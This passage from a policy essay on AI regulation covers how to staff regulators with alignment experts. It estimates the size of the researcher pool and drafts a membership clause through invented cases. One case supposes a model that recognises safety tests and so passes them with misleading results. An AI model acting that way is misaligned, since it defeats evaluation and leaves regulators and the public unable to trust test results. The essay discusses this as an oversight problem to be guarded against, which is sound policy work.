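Boeing's simulator test best shows why experts need access to the model itself, the test results and the training records. The law should let them choose what to inspect, because a developer that chooses for them can leave out unfavorable information without lying. Wider access increases the chance of a leak, so the regulator would need security nearly as strong as the developer's.

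Requiring the regulator to publish the advice, along with written reasons if it rejects it, addresses the problem that the reactor committee faced over Fermi 1. The regulator can still disagree, but legislators and courts can examine the advice and the reasons. Publication may also make advisers more guarded, particularly if they hope to work in industry later.

Recusal rules, which keep experts out of decisions about companies they have ties to, are meant to address the kind of bias found among drug advisers. Waiting periods before and after the job reduce the influence of past and future employers, but long ones have serious drawbacks in such a young field.

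The pay rule would cost the most of these. According to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들* in the Korean daily 세계일보, Anthropic has advertised alignment research jobs at $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and OpenAI has offered $380,000 to $500,000 plus shares for a related job. Paying twelve specialists the midpoint of Anthropic's range would cost a regulator $5.1 million a year, about half the budget of the American testing centre.

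Even that might not be enough. METR, which had 35 staff in August 2026, was offering salaries of up to $503,000 a year and still struggled to find people, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it could raise the money to grow but was limited by the number of researchers.

### Are there enough alignment researchers?

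By a rough public count, about 620 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025. About 90 of them worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Another 125 or so either worked for security companies, forecasting groups and organisations that mainly train or host other researchers, or were duplicates from a group listed twice. That leaves about 400 potential alignment experts outside the big developers, of whom about 50 already worked for Britain's AI Security Institute.

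The figure of 400 could be too high, because it includes some administrators and beginners, or too low, because it mostly covers organisations that call themselves AI safety groups and so misses many academics. More than four-fifths of the AI safety papers that two leading machine-learning conferences accepted in 2026 had no identified link to the best-known safety organisations or funders. The researchers who wrote these papers could greatly enlarge the pool, but many of them study subjects such as resistance to attacks, which need not involve alignment.

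A ban on developers' current employees might exclude about half of the people with relevant expertise. Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* That count uses a broader definition of safety that includes security and users' mental health, but three of the companies said it was too low.

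To compare supply with demand, suppose ten governments adopted the same design. The staff numbers in the table are assumptions, chosen to be modest for regulators that have to run their own tests.

| Design | Alignment experts each government needs | Total for ten governments |
|---|---|---|
| One reserved seat, with no specialist staff | 1 | 10 |
| Mixed board with one reserved seat and 12 specialists | 13 | 130 |
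| Scherer's agency with two alignment experts on the board and 20 on the staff | 22 | 220 |
| Panel with eight alignment researchers, each working one day a week | 8, or 1.6 full-time posts | 80, or 16 full-time posts |
| Regulatory market with seven shared firms, each employing 20 alignment experts | 6 in the licensing agency, plus the shared firms | 60 in government and 140 in the firms |

Ten reserved seats would be easy to fill. Ten mixed boards with specialist staff would need about a third of the 400, and ten agencies like Scherer's would need more than half. A regulatory market would need 146 experts for one country but only six more for a second, because the same firms could work in both. A panel uses little of its members' time, so they can keep their research jobs. It can't replace full-time staff, though, because somebody has to run the tests between meetings.

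The number of experienced people is smaller than these totals. Only about 300 people worldwide worked on technical AI safety in 2022, so not many more than 300 can have four years in the field now. If half of those have since joined developers or left the field, about 150 remain. Ten regulators that each wanted an experienced board member, a deputy and a head of testing would need 30 people, or one in five of those remaining.

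Junior researchers are much easier to find. Fellowship programmes expect to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, several times the number who worked in the field a year earlier. The field's full-time workforce has been growing by about 21 per cent a year, and at that rate it would double in less than four years. But hiring demand for AI safety jobs also rose 91 per cent in a year, according to LinkedIn, as cited by 세계일보.

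Hiring 130 people for regulators, almost four times METR's staff, would also take them away from other useful work, since the regulators would probably recruit from METR and similar organisations. Guha and colleagues warn that regulation that ignores what institutions can do may be no more than window dressing. A law that required twelve experienced alignment specialists at every regulator could easily have that result, with agencies giving the title to whomever they could hire. Requiring a few experienced people at first and letting them train the rest would be more realistic.

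### A clause for a seven-member regulator

Imagine a national regulator whose seven members vote on whether developers may release their most advanced models. The legislature wants one member to understand alignment, and the first draft of its law is short:

> One member must be an expert in AI alignment. The minister appoints all members.

Four invented cases test this draft.

**A weak candidate meets the wording.** The minister proposes a man who spent ten years managing "responsible AI" at a bank. He wrote its policy on making chatbots reflect the bank's values, but he has never tested whether a model behaves as intended. Since researchers themselves use "alignment" for several different things, a court would probably let the appointment stand. The legislature replaces the draft with a definition based on work, and gives the national academy of sciences control of the list:

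> (1) One member must have led, in the past five years, at least two research projects that tested whether AI models behave as their developers intend, or that corrected models that did not. The national academy of sciences must name three candidates and publish its reasons, and the minister must choose this member from among them.

The manager no longer qualifies. The new definition also excludes a superb engineer who has built many such tests but never led a project, and a mathematician whose work on imperfect rewards has been purely theoretical. If a quarter of the 400 researchers outside the big developers meet the definition, and one in ten of those would accept the job, the academy has to choose three people from a pool of ten. The pool would be even smaller if the member had to be a citizen. The academy may also prefer candidates with famous publications to people who have spent their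 time testing models for a government.

**Colleagues outvote the expert.** A developer submits a model with excellent test results. The alignment member suspects that the model recognised the tests, but the other six members are satisfied and vote to approve it. Under Paragraph (1), she can only vote against approval.

A veto would solve this problem and create a worse one. As the earlier delegation example showed, a strongly biased expert who controls the decision can do more harm than having no expert. The legislature therefore gives her time and information instead:

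> (2) This member may inspect any model, test result or training record that the regulator can obtain. Up to four times a year, the member may postpone a decision for 21 days and choose a test for the staff to run. If the regulator then decides against the member's advice, it must publish the advice and its reasons, leaving out only confidential material.

The member can now find out whether her suspicion was right and show colleagues the result. She can delay decisions by at most 84 days a year in total, though these delays harm developers and anyone who would have benefited from an earlier release. The limit also makes her warnings more believable, because she has to save her objections for the cases that worry her most.

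A developer could still wait until the alignment expert had used all four of her delays before submitting a doubtful model. Letting the board grant her a fifth wouldn't help much, since the other members are the ones who disagree with her. A higher limit would help, but it would also mean more delay. Some tests also take longer than the 21 days allowed, and if her test finds nothing, the other six members can approve the model even if she still doubts it.

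**The minister withdraws the appointment.** The minister chooses a researcher from the academy's list and announces her name. Three days later, he learns that she has criticised the government's plans for AI, and withdraws the offer. Paragraphs (1) and (2) don't prevent this, and they don't prevent him from leaving the seat empty afterwards. The legislature adds:

> (3) The member serves a single four-year term, which begins when the minister announces the appointment. The minister may remove the member only for incapacity, serious misconduct or a breach of paragraph (4), and only after a court has confirmed the grounds. While the seat is empty, the regulator's chief scientist, who must also meet the definition in paragraph (1), has the powers in paragraph (2).

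A court might take months to remove an expert who had misbehaved, and nobody could remove one who was honest but poor at the job. An expert's knowledge could also become outdated before the four years were over. Each regulator would have to find two qualified people instead of one, so ten regulators would need 20.

In the United States, the limit on removal might not survive a legal challenge. If it were struck down, the chief scientist would matter more, because dismissing the member would not end the power to postpone a decision. The minister could still pressure the chief scientist or cut the regulator's budget, and a membership clause can do very little against a government that wants the whole regulator to fail.

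**The expert has ties to a developer.** The academy's best candidate left a large developer six months ago. She still owns shares in it, and its newest model is the first one the regulator has to consider. The clause so far would let her vote on it. The legislature adds:

> (4) Before taking office, the member must sell all shares in AI developers and publish every payment received from them in the past five years. The member may not take part in a decision about a developer that has paid the member, or the member's employer, in the past two years. For one year after leaving office, the member may not work for a developer whose models the member reviewed, and the regulator must keep paying the member's salary. The same rules apply to the chief scientist, who acts for the member in any decision the member cannot join.

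The candidate can now take the job and vote on other developers' models. If a third of the regulator's decisions concern her former employer, the chief scientist will have to handle those for the next 18 months. Her post and the chief scientist's can't both go to people who recently left the same company, which rules out some of the best pairs of candidates. Paying her for a year after she leaves adds a quarter to the salary cost of her four-year term. Shares in a private company can also be hard to sell, and some good candidates will refuse.

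Paragraph (4) covers payments but not free access to unreleased models, even though a developer can withdraw that access from a tester who displeases it. Covering access would exclude most outside testers of advanced models, so the legislature leaves it out and accepts some risk of bias.

The conflict rules also don't cover a member who has never taken money from a developer but believes that no advanced model should ever be released. The academy could consider that belief when it writes its list, but the academy might hold the same belief. The limit in paragraph (2) is better protection, because she can postpone only four decisions a year, and the other six members can still outvote her once the tests are complete.
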